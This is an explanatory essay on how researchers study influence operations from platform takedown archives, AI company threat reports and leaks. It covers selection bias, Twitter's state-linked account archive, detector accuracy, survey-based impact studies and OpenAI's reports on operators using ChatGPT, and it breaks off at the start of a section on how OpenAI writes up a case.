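# Studying AI influence operations from takedown archives, threat reports and leaked documents

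## The kinds of evidence and how an operation ends up in them

An influence operation is a coordinated attempt to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. An embassy that praises its government under its own name may be making propaganda, but it isn't running an influence operation, because it isn't hiding its role. The content of an operation can be true, and the feelings it stirs up can be real. In May 2016, two groups of protesters faced each other outside an Islamic centre in Houston, one answering a Facebook call from "Heart of Texas" and the other a call from "United Muslims of America". Neither organiser existed, and the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation in St Petersburg, ran both pages, as Tian and Rizoiu recount in *Cross-Platform Production Signatures of State-Linked Information Operations* (2026).

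Running an influence operation takes a great deal of writing, often in a foreign language. Before language models (programs that generate text in reply to instructions), operators could use automated accounts, which were cheap but repetitive and bad at conversation, or hire staff, who could pass for ordinary people but cost money and worked slowly. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues that language models remove much of this trade-off, because a model can draft replies, put an argument into local idiom, adjust the tone for each community and keep up a persona over a long time.

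The documented cases are more mundane. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a campaign on behalf of Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged cult leader from Russia whom police had arrested in Argentina. The people running it, most of whom wrote to ChatGPT in Russian, had it translate articles into Argentinian Spanish, write short news items for Facebook pages that posed as local outlets, and write comments to post under the campaign's own articles. The same report describes a user with ties to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on covert campaigns. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an operation that used ChatGPT mainly to write posts promoting a supposed think tank called the International Burke Institute. An operator also generated logos for a dozen Telegram channels. AI did only a modest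 share of the work in that operation. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 had been copied from elsewhere on the internet.

### Four kinds of source

Most of what the public knows about operations like these comes from four kinds of source, and nobody made any of them for research.

A takedown archive consists of accounts and posts that a platform publishes, or gives to researchers, after removing them for being part of an operation. Twitter's archive of state-linked accounts is the best-known example. *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* (2026) uses its data on 43 operations, including every tweet each account had posted since its creation and the account's profile details. Twitter no longer provides this data. Other platforms never released as much. François and douek (2021) found in *The Accidental Origins, Underappreciated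 Limits, and Enduring Promises of Platform Transparency Reporting* that Facebook's monthly reports gave totals and a few sample posts, and that Google's bulletins described each campaign in a sentence or two.

A moderator archive holds the posts, account lists and notes that an online community's moderators have kept and released. It covers only that community, but the moderators know it and can see which real members replied to the fake ones.

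A threat report, such as those OpenAI publishes, is a company's written account of misuse it found and stopped, usually without the underlying data. An AI company sees the instructions an operator typed, which no social network sees, but its readers get only a narrative and some screenshots.

A leaked corpus is a set of internal documents from an operator or contractor, made public without its consent, such as the papers of the Chinese company GoLaxy. Leaks typically contain plans, budgets and sales pitches, which can reveal intentions that a collection of posts would not, but the people who write these documents have a reason to exaggerate.

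### From operation to public record

Between an operation and a published archive or threat report lies a chain of steps, and an operation can drop out at any of them. It runs. It touches a company that looks for such things. The company detects it, investigates it, attributes it (that is, judges who ran it, with some stated degree of confidence) and discloses it. For an operation that runs, the chance that the public ever sees it is a product:

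P(seen) = P(touches) × P(detected | touches) × P(investigated | detected) × P(attributed | investigated) × P(disclosed | attributed)

The vertical bar means "given that", and each factor assumes all the earlier steps have happened. Even if an operation had an 80% chance of getting through each of the five steps, it would get through all five only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

The real values are unknown, but there is evidence about what pushes each one up or down. The first depends partly on what companies choose to do and what they can see. Platforms typically have no legal duty to remove influence operations, so whether and how they act is largely at their own discretion, as Tech Policy Press' *Old Meets New in Online Influence* points out. AI companies face a further gap because an operator can download an open-weight model and run it privately, where its developer can't see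 how it is used. The user with ties to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The status reports suggested that the campaign went ahead without OpenAI's model, and that the wider effort used AI models running on the operators' own machines. OpenAI could work this out because the same user asked ChatGPT to edit the reports.

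Companies often detect an operation because another company found it first. OpenAI began looking into a Russian operation aimed at Africa after a lead from Meta, and Reddit's chief technology officer has said that Reddit always investigates when other platforms publish findings. The companies' chances of catching a given operation are therefore correlated. Even a detected operation may never reach an investigator, because automated spam filters can remove its accounts first. François and douek explain that the operation is then counted only in a large total in a different report.

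Attribution mattered most at Twitter, which added an operation to its archive only if it could reliably tie it to a government. This is hard to do well, and Twitter once had to move 228 accounts from Russia to Venezuela. In the Carnegie Endowment collection edited by Jackson, Smith and colleagues (2022), three Twitter staff members complained that strict attribution standards, which the field had borrowed from cybersecurity, frequently decide what gets disclosed, making noisy, spam-like campaigns less likely to be included. Facebook published networks whether or not it could name the sponsor, so attribution did not affect which networks it disclosed.

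A platform must then decide whether to publish what it found. No platform released detailed data on the 2017 operation against the French presidential election, although its methods were strikingly similar to those used in the American election a year before. Facebook disclosed networks linked to the American activist group Turning Point USA and to the political operative Roger Stone. Both spread across several platforms, but neither appeared in Google's or Twitter's disclosures. Google and Twitter disclosed Spamouflage, a spammy pro-Chinese network, but Facebook's reports did not include it. By the end of August 2021, according to François and douek's table, Facebook had disclosed 157 campaigns, Google 65, Twitter 38 and Reddit 3. These counts depend partly on what each platform chose to publish, so they don't show that Facebook's problem was fifty times the size of Reddit's.

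A few operators even want to be caught. Around the 2018 American midterm elections, the Internet Research Agency publicly boasted that it controlled the vote, apparently hoping that exposure would achieve what its campaign could not.

Operations do not drop out of the chain at random, so those in an archive differ systematically from those missing from it. This is called selection bias. As an invented example, suppose 100 operations run in a year. Sixty are clumsy, with bad grammar and accounts that all post at once, and forty are careful. If companies catch and disclose half of the clumsy ones and one in twenty of the careful ones, the archive will hold 30 clumsy operations and 2 careful ones. About 94% of the operations in the archive will be clumsy, compared with 60% of all operations that year.

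A researcher has to start from the archive, which in this example holds 30 clumsy operations and 2 careful ones. If the researcher knew that companies caught half of the clumsy operations and 5% of the careful ones, they could correct the bias by division (30 ÷ 0.5 = 60 clumsy operations, and 2 ÷ 0.05 = 40 careful ones). Without those rates, they can't tell from the archive how many operations there were, because the same 32 cases are consistent with very different totals. If companies caught half of the careful operations too, there were 64 operations in all. If they caught only one careful operation in a hundred, there were 200 careful operations out of 260, and only 23% were clumsy.

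Trends in the archive can be just as misleading. If 20 of the 60 clumsy operations become careful, say because a language model now corrects their grammar, the archive falls from 32 operations to 23 (20 of the 40 clumsy ones and 3 of the 60 careful ones). A reader might well report that influence operations are in decline, although there are still 100. AI can also make operations easier to detect, because an operator who uses ChatGPT exposes the operation to one more company that looks for them. OpenAI found the International Burke Institute this way, starting from some generated social media posts and working outwards to the website.

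Archives contain only what a company caught, and collecting fresh data from a live platform introduces the opposite bias, because a search of old posts finds only those that have survived. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Content Moderation Survivor Bias* explains that moderators need days to remove spam, so in newly gathered data spam will very often seem to have just increased. Bastos (2022), in *Five Challenges in Detection and Mitigation of Disinformation on Social Media*, reports that 33% of tweets from the run-up to Britain's Brexit referendum had since disappeared, whereas studies before 2016 had found under 4% for tweets in general. Some of the missing tweets will have come from ordinary users cleaning up their accounts, but with the tweets gone, it is very hard to say how many.

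### Five questions to keep apart

A single disclosure tends to prompt several conclusions at once, and the evidence for them is rarely of equal strength.

The most basic question is whether the operation existed at all. Many accounts saying the same thing may not be coordinated. In 2019 Reddit looked at two forums full of low-quality, one-sided posts about Hong Kong and found no sign of widespread coordination; the people posting seemed sincere. A document may describe a plan that was never carried out. One ChatGPT user who worked with Rybar, a Russian network with a large following on Telegram, drafted proposals for interference in African elections, the most ambitious with a budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI could not find matching activity on the ground.

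Platforms have an advantage over outsiders in working out who ran an operation. Renée DiResta, who used to analyse takedowns at the Stanford Internet Observatory, explains in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that they can see internet addresses, login patterns and device information that outsiders cannot. Even so, such signals might make Twitter confident that a network operated from China without showing who directed it. Outsiders have to rely on cruder evidence. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on Twitter accounts using only the timing and type of each action, then applied them to Reddit, where the models gave a known Russian account a higher score than an ordinary one 90 to 94% of the time. But the scores did not consistently identify which operation an account belonged to.

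Researchers generally need information from the AI company to learn how operators used AI. An archive of posts does not record what wrote them, and style alone is an increasingly poor guide. In two of OpenAI's cases, someone had removed the em dashes that readers take as a sign of machine writing. But each company can see only what happens on its own products. In the operation aimed at Africa, a person who wrote articles with ChatGPT also appears to have made images with Google's Gemini, and OpenAI knew this only from what the user pasted into ChatGPT.

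How common any of this is depends on the denominator, the total number of operations, seen and unseen. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Applying this method to the disclosures of two companies that share leads would make the estimated total too low, because the method requires independent catches and shared leads increase the overlap. Generalising is risky even among the visible operations. *Five Myths About Influence Operations* re-tested five popular claims on the archives of seven state campaigns, some 25 million tweets, and every claim weakened or reversed. The denominator can also be missing within a single case. In 2026 X, formerly Twitter, announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, of which about 200 posted about American AI and energy policy. DiResta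 complains that X did not explain what the rest were doing. Politicians were soon talking as if all 200,000 had been stirring up opposition to data centres.

These sources are least suited to answering the question people usually ask, which is whether an operation worked. Counting posts does not answer it because, in DiResta's words, "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact." In *On Disinformation*, Wanless (2020) explains that measuring impact requires a baseline from before the operation, a reason to link the operation to any change, and a way to track that change. Takedown archives and threat reports contain almost no data on what people came to believe or do. Olejnik and colleagues can compare an audience exposed to an operation with an identical one that was not, but only because their audience is simulated, and they do not present the result as an estimate of persuasion in the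 real world.

### The Breakout Scale

Because persuasion is hard to observe, investigators usually measure spread instead, commonly with the Breakout Scale. Ben Nimmo, an investigator of influence operations, published the scale with the Brookings Institution in 2020 and explained it again in a chapter for Jackson and colleagues. It places an operation, or one moment in it, in one of six categories based on how many communities see its content and how many platforms it is on. A community here is a group of like-minded people with a common source of news, such as a Facebook group or the readers of a local paper. Nimmo took the idea of categories from the grading of tropical storms.

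| Category | What has happened | One of Nimmo's examples |
|---|---|---|
| One | The content stays on one platform and in one community | Twitter bots that only retweet each other |
| Two | It is on several platforms without leaving its community, or reaches several communities on one platform | Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation that posted forgeries on more than 300 platforms and forums to almost no response |
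| Three | It is on several platforms and reaches several communities on each | Spamouflage in late 2020, when influencers in several countries picked it up |
| Four | Mainstream media report it uncritically | A 2017 *Los Angeles Times* article that embedded two tweets from Internet Research Agency accounts |
| Five | A celebrity or leading politician amplifies it | Jeremy Corbyn, then leader of the British opposition, presenting documents that Secondary Infektion had planted |
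| Six | It causes a direct effect in the world, or poses a credible risk of one | Pakistan summoning the Swiss ambassador over an event staged by a pro-Indian operation |

An operation that lasts for years is best rated at several points in time, because its category can change. Secondary Infektion stayed in Category Two for nearly all of its run and reached Category Five once, weeks before a British general election.

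Nimmo meant the scale to help investigators decide what is urgent while an investigation is still going on and the data are incomplete, which is why he speaks of "potential impact". He reasons that an operation can affect only people who see it, so going unseen is a sign of failure, but reaching an audience is not enough for success. The scale is therefore better at ruling out persuasion than at establishing it. Corbyn's press conference put the leaked documents in front of a very large audience, and a rating of Five reflects that exposure but does not show whether any voters changed sides.

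An operation's rating rises when its content crosses from one kind of audience to another, so the categories do not track audience size either. OpenAI put the Rudnev campaign at the low end of Category Four because regional news outlets in Argentina had published some of its articles, although its typical Facebook post drew fewer than ten reactions. It put the Rybar network at the top of Category Three. Rybar's main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, and one tweet from the operation had more than 150,000 views, but mainstream news outlets had not picked it up.

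Some operations don't aim to spread. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* discusses a remark by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, after it shut down an operation in 2025 that ran fake personas for paying clients. Anthropic thought that operations built on relationships and on fitting into a community would need to be measured differently, and it expected more of them as AI made them cheaper. An account that spent six months befriending twenty people in one forum and persuaded half of them would still be in Category One.

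## Twitter's archive of state-linked accounts

On 17 October 2018 Twitter released about 10 million tweets and more than 2 million images, videos and other files from accounts it had removed for suspected foreign interference. The accounts included 3,841 affiliated with the Internet Research Agency and 770 that may have operated from Iran, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Twitter shares millions of tweets linked to Russia and Iran* (2018). Anyone could download the data, which Twitter kept adding to for more than three years, and no other platform has released as complete an archive.

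Until then researchers had little data to work with. When Facebook removed a batch of Internet Research Agency accounts in April 2018, it published a folder with three PDFs and two pictures. The House Intelligence Committee had released 3,517 of the agency's Facebook adverts as redacted PDFs (Seckin, Pote and colleagues, 2024, *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations*). Tumblr published a list of usernames some months before Twitter released its archive, so Twitter's claim that its archive was the industry's first isn't quite right, but Tumblr's list had much less detail.

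François and douek trace the archive to the outcry after the 2016 American election, when Congress wanted answers and the platforms had no clear rules against influence operations and no team in charge of stopping them. It was not designed as a research tool. In September 2017 Twitter announced that 22 of the roughly 450 accounts Facebook had identified had counterparts on Twitter. By October 2018 its count had risen to 3,841 accounts. Publishing the data was easier because the accounts were fake. Platforms usually cite their users' privacy when they refuse to publish data, and in this case there was little privacy to protect.

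Twitter gave the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of the Atlantic Council think tank, a brief advance look at the data. The lab noted in *#TrollTracker* that journalists and researchers had already reported most of the accounts but had not had their full output in one place. From the archive, the lab found that the Internet Research Agency had posted far more in Russian than in English, especially in late 2014 and early 2015, when Russia was fighting in Ukraine and facing protests at home. The agency had started with an operation aimed at Russians, which grew into the one Americans discovered in 2017.

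### What the files held

For each account, the archive gave the profile description, follower numbers and creation date. For each tweet, it gave the text, language and time, any hashtags, links and mentions, the tweet it replied to or retweeted, and the name of the app that sent it. The record covered an account's entire history, so if an operator had hijacked or repurposed an account, the file mixes years of a stranger's tweets with the propaganda. One Chinese dataset spans 12 years, but that doesn't mean the campaign lasted that long.

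X explains that the datasets leave out posts that had already been deleted, and that some accounts it tied to an operation never posted and so don't appear. Jahn and Rendsvig (2023), in *Towards Detecting Inauthentic Coordination in Twitter Likes Data*, note that Twitter's releases also didn't include which users liked or retweeted a given post. An operation that bought likes to push a politician's tweet up people's feeds would therefore leave almost no trace in the data. The files also didn't show who had seen the posts.

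Twitter also masked many of the names. For accounts with fewer than 5,000 followers, the public version replaced identifying details such as the user ID and screen name with a hash, a string of characters computed from the original by a function that is impractical to reverse. The same name always produces the same hash, so a researcher could follow a masked account through thousands of tweets and see it talking to another masked account. But the researcher couldn't look up the account's original identity or match it to data from elsewhere. Twitter masked the accounts to protect real people it might have wrongly accused or whose accounts might have been hacked. Researchers could apply for the unmasked version if they signed an agreement on its use.

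By early 2022 the public archive held, by X's count, 37 datasets from 17 countries, with more than 200 million posts and nine terabytes of media. *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (Luceri, Pantè and colleagues, 2023) reports over 141 datasets from 21 countries, and *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* counts 43 operations taken down between 2018 and 2021. Twitter released files in batches, and where one operation ends and another begins is a matter of judgement, so the archive gives no single count of the operations Twitter caught. Seckin and colleagues, for example, kept three Iranian campaigns separate, although Twitter's documentation would have let them merge the three into one.

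### How the releases stopped

In early 2022 Twitter ended the public releases and set up the Twitter Moderation Research Consortium, a group of vetted outsiders who would get new data unmasked. Members had to work or study at a university, newsroom or non-profit and promise not to pass the data to governments. Twitter also planned to start sharing campaigns it could not tie to a state, which would have filled the archive's biggest gap.

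Twitter opened applications to its Moderation Research Consortium in September 2022 and had accepted about 50 researchers by 27 October, when Elon Musk bought the company. Dang (2023), in *Twitter research group stall complicates compliance with new EU law*, reported that at least a dozen new datasets were in preparation at the time, and that nearly all of the 10 to 15 employees who worked on the programme then left. Two members told her that Twitter had never formally closed the Consortium. But it stopped sending data, and the Stanford Internet Observatory, one of the Consortium's most active users, no longer had a contact at Twitter.

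In February 2023 Twitter told academics that it would also end their free use of its API, the interface programs use to request data. One tool had given researchers about 10 million tweets a month. The Japan Times (2023) reported that researchers had cancelled, suspended or changed more than 100 studies because of the new restrictions. Researchers thus lost the archive and the cheapest means of comparing it with ordinary Twitter activity within a few months of each other. European law now gives vetted researchers another way to get platform data.

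The last public release came before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so people typed or copied almost everything in the archive, with help from simple automation. The archive is a good record of state operations before language models, but it contains hardly any examples of later ones.

### The rule for getting in

Twitter archived only operations it could reliably tie to a state. If a company or political party ran a campaign, or nobody could identify its sponsor, Twitter would suspend the accounts but not archive them. François and douek found in 2021 that the archive held none of the American domestic campaigns Facebook had disclosed. Twitter's rule explains their absence, but not why Google left them out too after promising to cover domestic campaigns as well as foreign ones.

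Limiting the archive to state-linked accounts had an advantage, because publishing every tweet from an account is much easier to defend when the account belongs to a state than when it might belong to an over-enthusiastic activist. Platforms that covered more kinds of operation published much less about each one.

| Platform | What an operation had to be | What the platform published | Campaigns disclosed by 31 August 2021 |
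|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | People working together to mislead, with fake accounts at the centre | Totals and sample posts, with fuller data for chosen research groups | 157 |
| Google | A "coordinated influence operation campaign", which Google never precisely defined | A sentence or two on each | 65 |
| Twitter | Manipulation that Twitter could reliably tie to a state | Every account and its surviving posts | 38 |
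| Reddit | "Content manipulation", loosely described | Usually a list of usernames, with staff answering questions in the comments | 3 |

Attribution errors can also make an operation look very different from what it was. Data available in 2018 seemed to show that the Internet Research Agency tweeted far more in mid-2017, well after the election, than it had in 2016. The Senate Intelligence Committee displayed a chart of the spike at a hearing. Bloomberg News reported that as much as 95% of the agency's English-language tweets in October 2017 pushed stories copied from one hyper-partisan American site. In February 2019, Twitter removed 228 accounts from the Russian dataset and attributed them to a separate network in Venezuela. The Moscow Times' *Twitter Says Troll Accounts Linked to Russia Were Actually Venezuelan, Revises Data* (2019) reports that these accounts, not Russian ones, had produced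 the surge, and that researchers at Clemson University had to revise their own database of the agency's tweets.

The 228 accounts were only about 6% of the 3,841. Twitter had noticed, among other similarities, that they signed up with the same fairly obscure internet phone provider as the Russian accounts, which was decent evidence but misleading. Outsiders couldn't check it because Twitter didn't publish such signals. Still, François and douek mention that Twitter's head of site integrity credited an independent researcher with spotting the first inconsistency. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reports that later the same year Twitter reassigned 33 accounts from the Internet Research Agency to a commercial entity in Venezuela. ASPI, an Australian think tank, describes 764 Venezuelan accounts that Twitter removed in January 2019. Their behaviour resembled the Russian agency's, but Twitter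 couldn't tie them to a government campaign.

Twitter didn't always follow its own rule. The archive includes Spamouflage, although in 2021 the companies had not publicly agreed that it could be reliably traced to the Chinese state. Google also listed the network, but acknowledged that most of the 186 YouTube channels in one batch posted nonpolitical spam. Facebook left it out without giving a reason. Twitter also acted against NAEBC, a Russia-linked campaign, but never included it in the archive. Between February and October 2021, Twitter added nothing to the archive, though its investigators were still working.

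François and douek suspect that a platform's choice between calling a network spam and calling it an influence operation depends partly on the consequences of each label. People expect a detailed disclosure of an influence operation but not of spam, so a company that wants to avoid awkward questions has a reason to call the network spam, while one that wants to look vigilant before an election has a reason to call it an influence operation. Governments also influence these choices by sending the platforms tips. Facebook once removed a network run by people associated with the French military, which targeted Mali and the Central African Republic and opposed Russian campaigns there. *Politico* then revealed that the French government had been emailing Facebook evidence about Russia's campaigns in Africa.

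### Training detectors on the archive

Computer scientists have mainly used the archive to train and test detectors, programs that try to pick out an operation's accounts. Twitter's files supply those accounts, but a detector also needs ordinary accounts for comparison, called controls, and its reported accuracy depends heavily on which ones researchers pick. Seckin and colleagues list some earlier choices. One team used random account numbers together with people who followed at least five American politicians. Another tried members of Congress and of the British parliament, academics and security researchers, users of a trending hashtag, and popular accounts. Telling a Russian troll from an academic is not very hard, so high accuracy on that comparison does not show that a detector can do the task a platform faces.

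Seckin and colleagues wanted control accounts that were discussing the same things as each operation at the same time. For each of 26 campaigns, they collected every hashtag the operation's accounts had used. They then searched Twitter for other accounts that had used one of those hashtags on the same day an operation's account did, and took up to 100 of each account's tweets from that day. This gave them more than 13 million posts from 303,000 accounts. The match is still loose, since in the median campaign the controls had used 31% of the operation's hashtags and were active on 44% of its dates.

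Luceri and colleagues used 49 million tweets from operations in six countries, along with controls that another team had gathered in much the same way. They assumed that people who act independently rarely behave alike in detail, so they looked for accounts that retweet the same posts, share the same links, use the same hashtags in the same order, retweet the same people within seconds, or post nearly identical text. For each kind of similarity, they built a network connecting similar accounts. Earlier detectors kept only the strongest connections and flagged the accounts at either end.

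Luceri and colleagues scored detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen operation account above a randomly chosen control. Guessing gives 0.5. With the settings that earlier papers had used, the five kinds of similarity had average scores between 0.47 and 0.61, hardly better than guessing. People had been using these methods for years without labelled data to test them on. Flagging accounts near the centre of a network combining all five raised the score to 0.84. A model trained on labelled accounts reached 0.95, and when they set it up cautiously, more than 95% of the accounts it flagged belonged to operations.

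It is unclear how far that result would carry over to a live platform, because Luceri and colleagues had whole histories for the operation accounts but at most 100 tweets for each control. Their Chinese data has roughly 2,660 tweets per operation account and 46 per control, which gives the operation accounts many more chances to share a link or hashtag with another account. The detector may therefore be separating accounts partly by the length of their record. Seckin and colleagues warn of the same mismatch in their data and suggest choosing accounts with similar periods of activity.

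Some of the other flaws push the reported accuracy down. Popular hashtags attract spammers, so a control group built on #crypto may include a network promoting a dubious coin. A detector that flagged the network would be right, but this would be scored as a mistake. The same would happen if it flagged a state operation that Twitter had missed. Jahn and Rendsvig note that outsiders can't know for certain which accounts are acting together and which merely agree. The labels mark the accounts Twitter caught, so a model trained on them learns to find similar accounts.

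A detector that does well on a test set can flag mostly ordinary accounts on a real platform, because operation accounts are much rarer there. As a made-up example, suppose a detector catches 80% of operation accounts and wrongly flags 0.5% of ordinary ones. On Luceri and colleagues' Chinese data, with 5,191 operation accounts and 76,286 controls, it would flag about 4,150 accounts correctly and 380 wrongly, so 92% of its flags would be right. On a million accounts of which 100 belong to an operation, it would flag 80 correctly and about 5,000 wrongly, so fewer than 2% of its flags would be right.

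*Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* (2026), by three researchers at Indiana University, reported much lower scores on the 26 labelled campaigns, using a detector that wasn't trained on the labels. The detector counted how many kinds of behaviour, such as shared links or synchronised posting, tied an account to some other account more closely than expected by chance. Its median AUC was 0.56, which rose to 0.64 when the researchers added the use of the same apps to post. They also looked at the method that scored 0.84 for Luceri and colleagues, but the combined networks in their data were so dense that being near the centre meant little. Training on labels, merging a country's campaigns and filtering the accounts differently could all contribute to the gap between 0.64 and 0.95, but the two papers don't show how much each matters.

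### What researchers still find in it

Every archived tweet carries the name of the app that sent it, and the Indiana researchers found 3,877 different names. Accounts in the Saudi campaign posted through apps with names like "Twitter for I phone 0", which is easily mistaken for the official one. Another app imitated the popular client Tweetbot by replacing the letter O with an identical-looking Greek capital. In the Russian data, a group of 12 accounts used five apps and only retweeted, mixing real news outlets with invented local papers such as @TodayPittsburgh. Activity on four of the apps rose and fell together, hour by hour. Two other Russian clusters, using apps called "masss post4" and "masss post5", spread the same hoax about a chemical disaster but had no accounts in common, perhaps so that losing one cluster would not expose the other.

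The largest group contained 48 apps, each named "erased" plus a number, that appeared in a dozen unrelated campaigns. The researchers take this as a sign that somebody was renting out posting tools to several governments, though they say they can't confirm it. This conclusion needs more caution, because the names could also be placeholders that Twitter's systems inserted when an app was deleted. The shared pattern would then mean only that all these campaigns had used apps that no longer exist.

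Other recent work, such as *Five Myths About Influence Operations*, uses the old data to test common beliefs. Researchers can't extend the study of apps to newer operations in the same way because X has removed the app names from the data it provides.

### Data that disappears

A researcher without an archive has to search the live platform, where the newest spam is over-represented because moderators have had less time to remove it. If spammers post 1,000 messages every day and moderators remove half of whatever remains each day, today's search will find 1,000 messages from today, 500 from yesterday, and 250 and 125 from the two days before that. On a chart, spam would appear to rise eightfold in three days, although the spammers posted the same number of messages each day.

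In November 2022, a fire in a locked-down apartment building in the Chinese city of Urumqi set off protests across the country. People who searched Twitter for the names of Chinese cities found a flood of spam and adult content, and several analysts and news outlets suggested that the Chinese government was drowning out the news. David Thiel, then chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, tested this for the Stanford Cyber Policy Center. On 29 November he searched the previous week's posts for 39 city names and found a sharp rise on the 27th and 28th. When he searched those dates again on 8 December, the peak of about 70,000 posts on the 28th had shrunk by almost half, while the one on the 27th had fallen only modestly. The remaining posts rose and fell with the number of retweets, which came mostly from real people talking about the protests.

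Thiel also ran a search on 4 December, when the protests had largely ended, and it showed an even bigger "surge" in the two days before he ran it. A search covering a longer period showed that the spam had been common before the fire. He concluded that the spam was commercial and that much of the surge was an illusion, though he said Twitter's spam filters may really have been failing at the time. He added that a government trying to bury the protests would have flooded the protesters' own hashtags, which drew a modest 48,603 tweets.

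Deletion causes similar problems when researchers try to repeat a study. Platforms often forbid them from sharing tweets directly, so many teams publish only the ID numbers, and anyone checking the work must download the tweets again. *The Impact of Data Persistence Bias on Social Media Studies* (Elmas, 2023) used a 1% sample of Twitter that the Internet Archive had saved as the tweets appeared, and tried to collect the same tweets again in October 2021. It recovered 61% of a random sample from 2020 but only 15% of tweets about the QAnon conspiracy theory. Suspensions were the main cause, and on controversial topics the remaining tweets leaned further to the political left than the originals. An earlier study found that about 80% of tweets survived on average and that their wording was still broadly representative, but it included events like the Super Bowl, where moderators have less reason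 to remove tweets.

This kind of checking is hardest for influence operations, because moderators remove their accounts and operators sometimes delete their own. Jahn and Rendsvig warn that trying to collect the same data on coordinated accounts twice will probably fail. Seckin and colleagues avoided the problem by publishing the posts, with all names hashed. Others can now repeat a test on exactly the same data, though they can't link the accounts to anything outside it. However, the controls came from searches made years after the tweets, which could return only accounts that still existed. The controls therefore leave out the spammers and harassers whom Twitter had banned in the meantime, which probably makes the operation's accounts easier to pick out than they were among the users active at the time.

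### Matching the accounts to surveys

The archive has no information about the people who read the tweets. Within days of the first release, DFRLab judged that the operations had had little influence outside the United States, but it inferred this from the posts. Two teams got better evidence from people who had answered the same political questions before and after they could have encountered the Russian accounts.

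In *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes* (2019), Bail, Guay and colleagues used data from a different experiment, for which they had surveyed 1,239 American Republicans and Democrats who often used Twitter, once in October 2017 and again in November. The respondents had shared their Twitter names, and Twitter gave the team the unmasked list of 4,256 Internet Research Agency accounts. About 19% of respondents had at some point come into contact with one of these accounts, for instance by liking its tweets, following it or following somebody who mentioned it. The team compared respondents who first had contact between the two surveys with those who never had, and found no significant change on any of six measures, which included dislike of the other party, political ideology and the political accounts they followed. The people most likely to have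 had contact followed mostly accounts on their own side and took a strong interest in politics, so there may not have been much left to change.

After the team set aside anyone with earlier contact, only 44 people remained in the group of interest, against 1,106 others. A simple comparison of groups that size is likely to detect only effects of around 0.4 standard deviations or more. Modelling each person's earlier answers makes smaller effects detectable, but experiments with political advertising typically find effects of a few hundredths of a standard deviation at most. The study can therefore rule out a dramatic change in people's views during one month of 2017, the year after the election, but not much smaller changes. It also missed people who had seen a Russian tweet because a friend retweeted it, since Twitter deleted those retweets along with the originals, though the team's checks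 suggested this would not have altered the result.

Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, could study the 2016 election itself because their data on what appeared in people's Twitter feeds were collected during the campaign, before the deletions. The data covered 1,496 respondents whom the polling company YouGov interviewed between April and November. They estimated that 32 million Americans could have seen at least one Russian post. But in the final month the average respondent's feed had about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians, and the median respondent had none. One per cent of respondents accounted for 70% of the exposure. Strong Republicans, who were already very likely to vote for Donald Trump, had roughly nine times as many Russian posts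 in their feeds as Democrats or independents.

Eady and colleagues then compared each respondent's views in April with their views just before the election, and with their vote. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in respondents' positions on eight policy issues, their ideology, or how far apart they thought the candidates were. For 17 of 18 such outcomes, they could rule out a link larger than 0.2 standard deviations. On voting, they estimated that exposure had moved 0.18% of respondents away from Trump, with a 90% interval from 1.15% away from him to 0.78% towards him.

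Trump's victory rested on Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, which he won by about 0.23, 0.72 and 0.77 percentage points. Only about 21% of American adults used Twitter. If 0.78% of those users, the top of that interval, had switched from Hillary Clinton to Trump, and Twitter users voted at the same rate as everyone else, the margin across the whole electorate would have moved by about 0.3 points. This counts each switch twice, since one candidate loses a vote and the other gains it. A shift of that size could account for Trump's win in Michigan but not in the other two states, and Clinton needed all three.

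The study's weakness is that exposure was so concentrated. One per cent of 1,496 people is 15 people, so the estimates depend heavily on a few respondents, nearly all of them probably committed partisans. Eady and colleagues acknowledge that the result might have been different if the Russian posts had reached undecided voters instead. The study also counts posts that appeared in people's feeds, which they may not have read. It leaves out Facebook, images and videos, and the hacking of Democratic emails, and it can't measure whether the uproar over Russian interference damaged trust in elections. *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* mentions a working paper that did find changes in the frequency and tone of tweets by users whom the agency's bots had contacted, though its authors call the link correlational.

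Both designs would be hard to repeat for an operation that uses AI. Bail and colleagues needed Twitter to hand over the real account names. Eady and colleagues needed a record of people's feeds from before the fake accounts were removed, so a team would have to start recording before it knew which accounts were fake.

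## OpenAI's threat reports on influence operations

Twitter's last public release came out months before ChatGPT. Since then, the fullest public evidence on how operators use language models has come from OpenAI, which can read what they type. The company began publishing threat reports in February 2024 and turned to influence operations that May with *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024). In the subtitle, OpenAI said its services had not significantly increased the operations' audiences. By October 2026 OpenAI had exposed 30 influence operations, about one a month, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), an article on a small AI news site.

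For the first two years, most influence cases appeared in collections alongside romance scams and malware. In 2026, OpenAI also published separate reports on several campaigns.

### How OpenAI writes up a case

Most write-ups have four parts, headed actor, behaviour, completions (what a model writes in reply to a prompt) and impact. A Philippine case in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) shows what goes into each.

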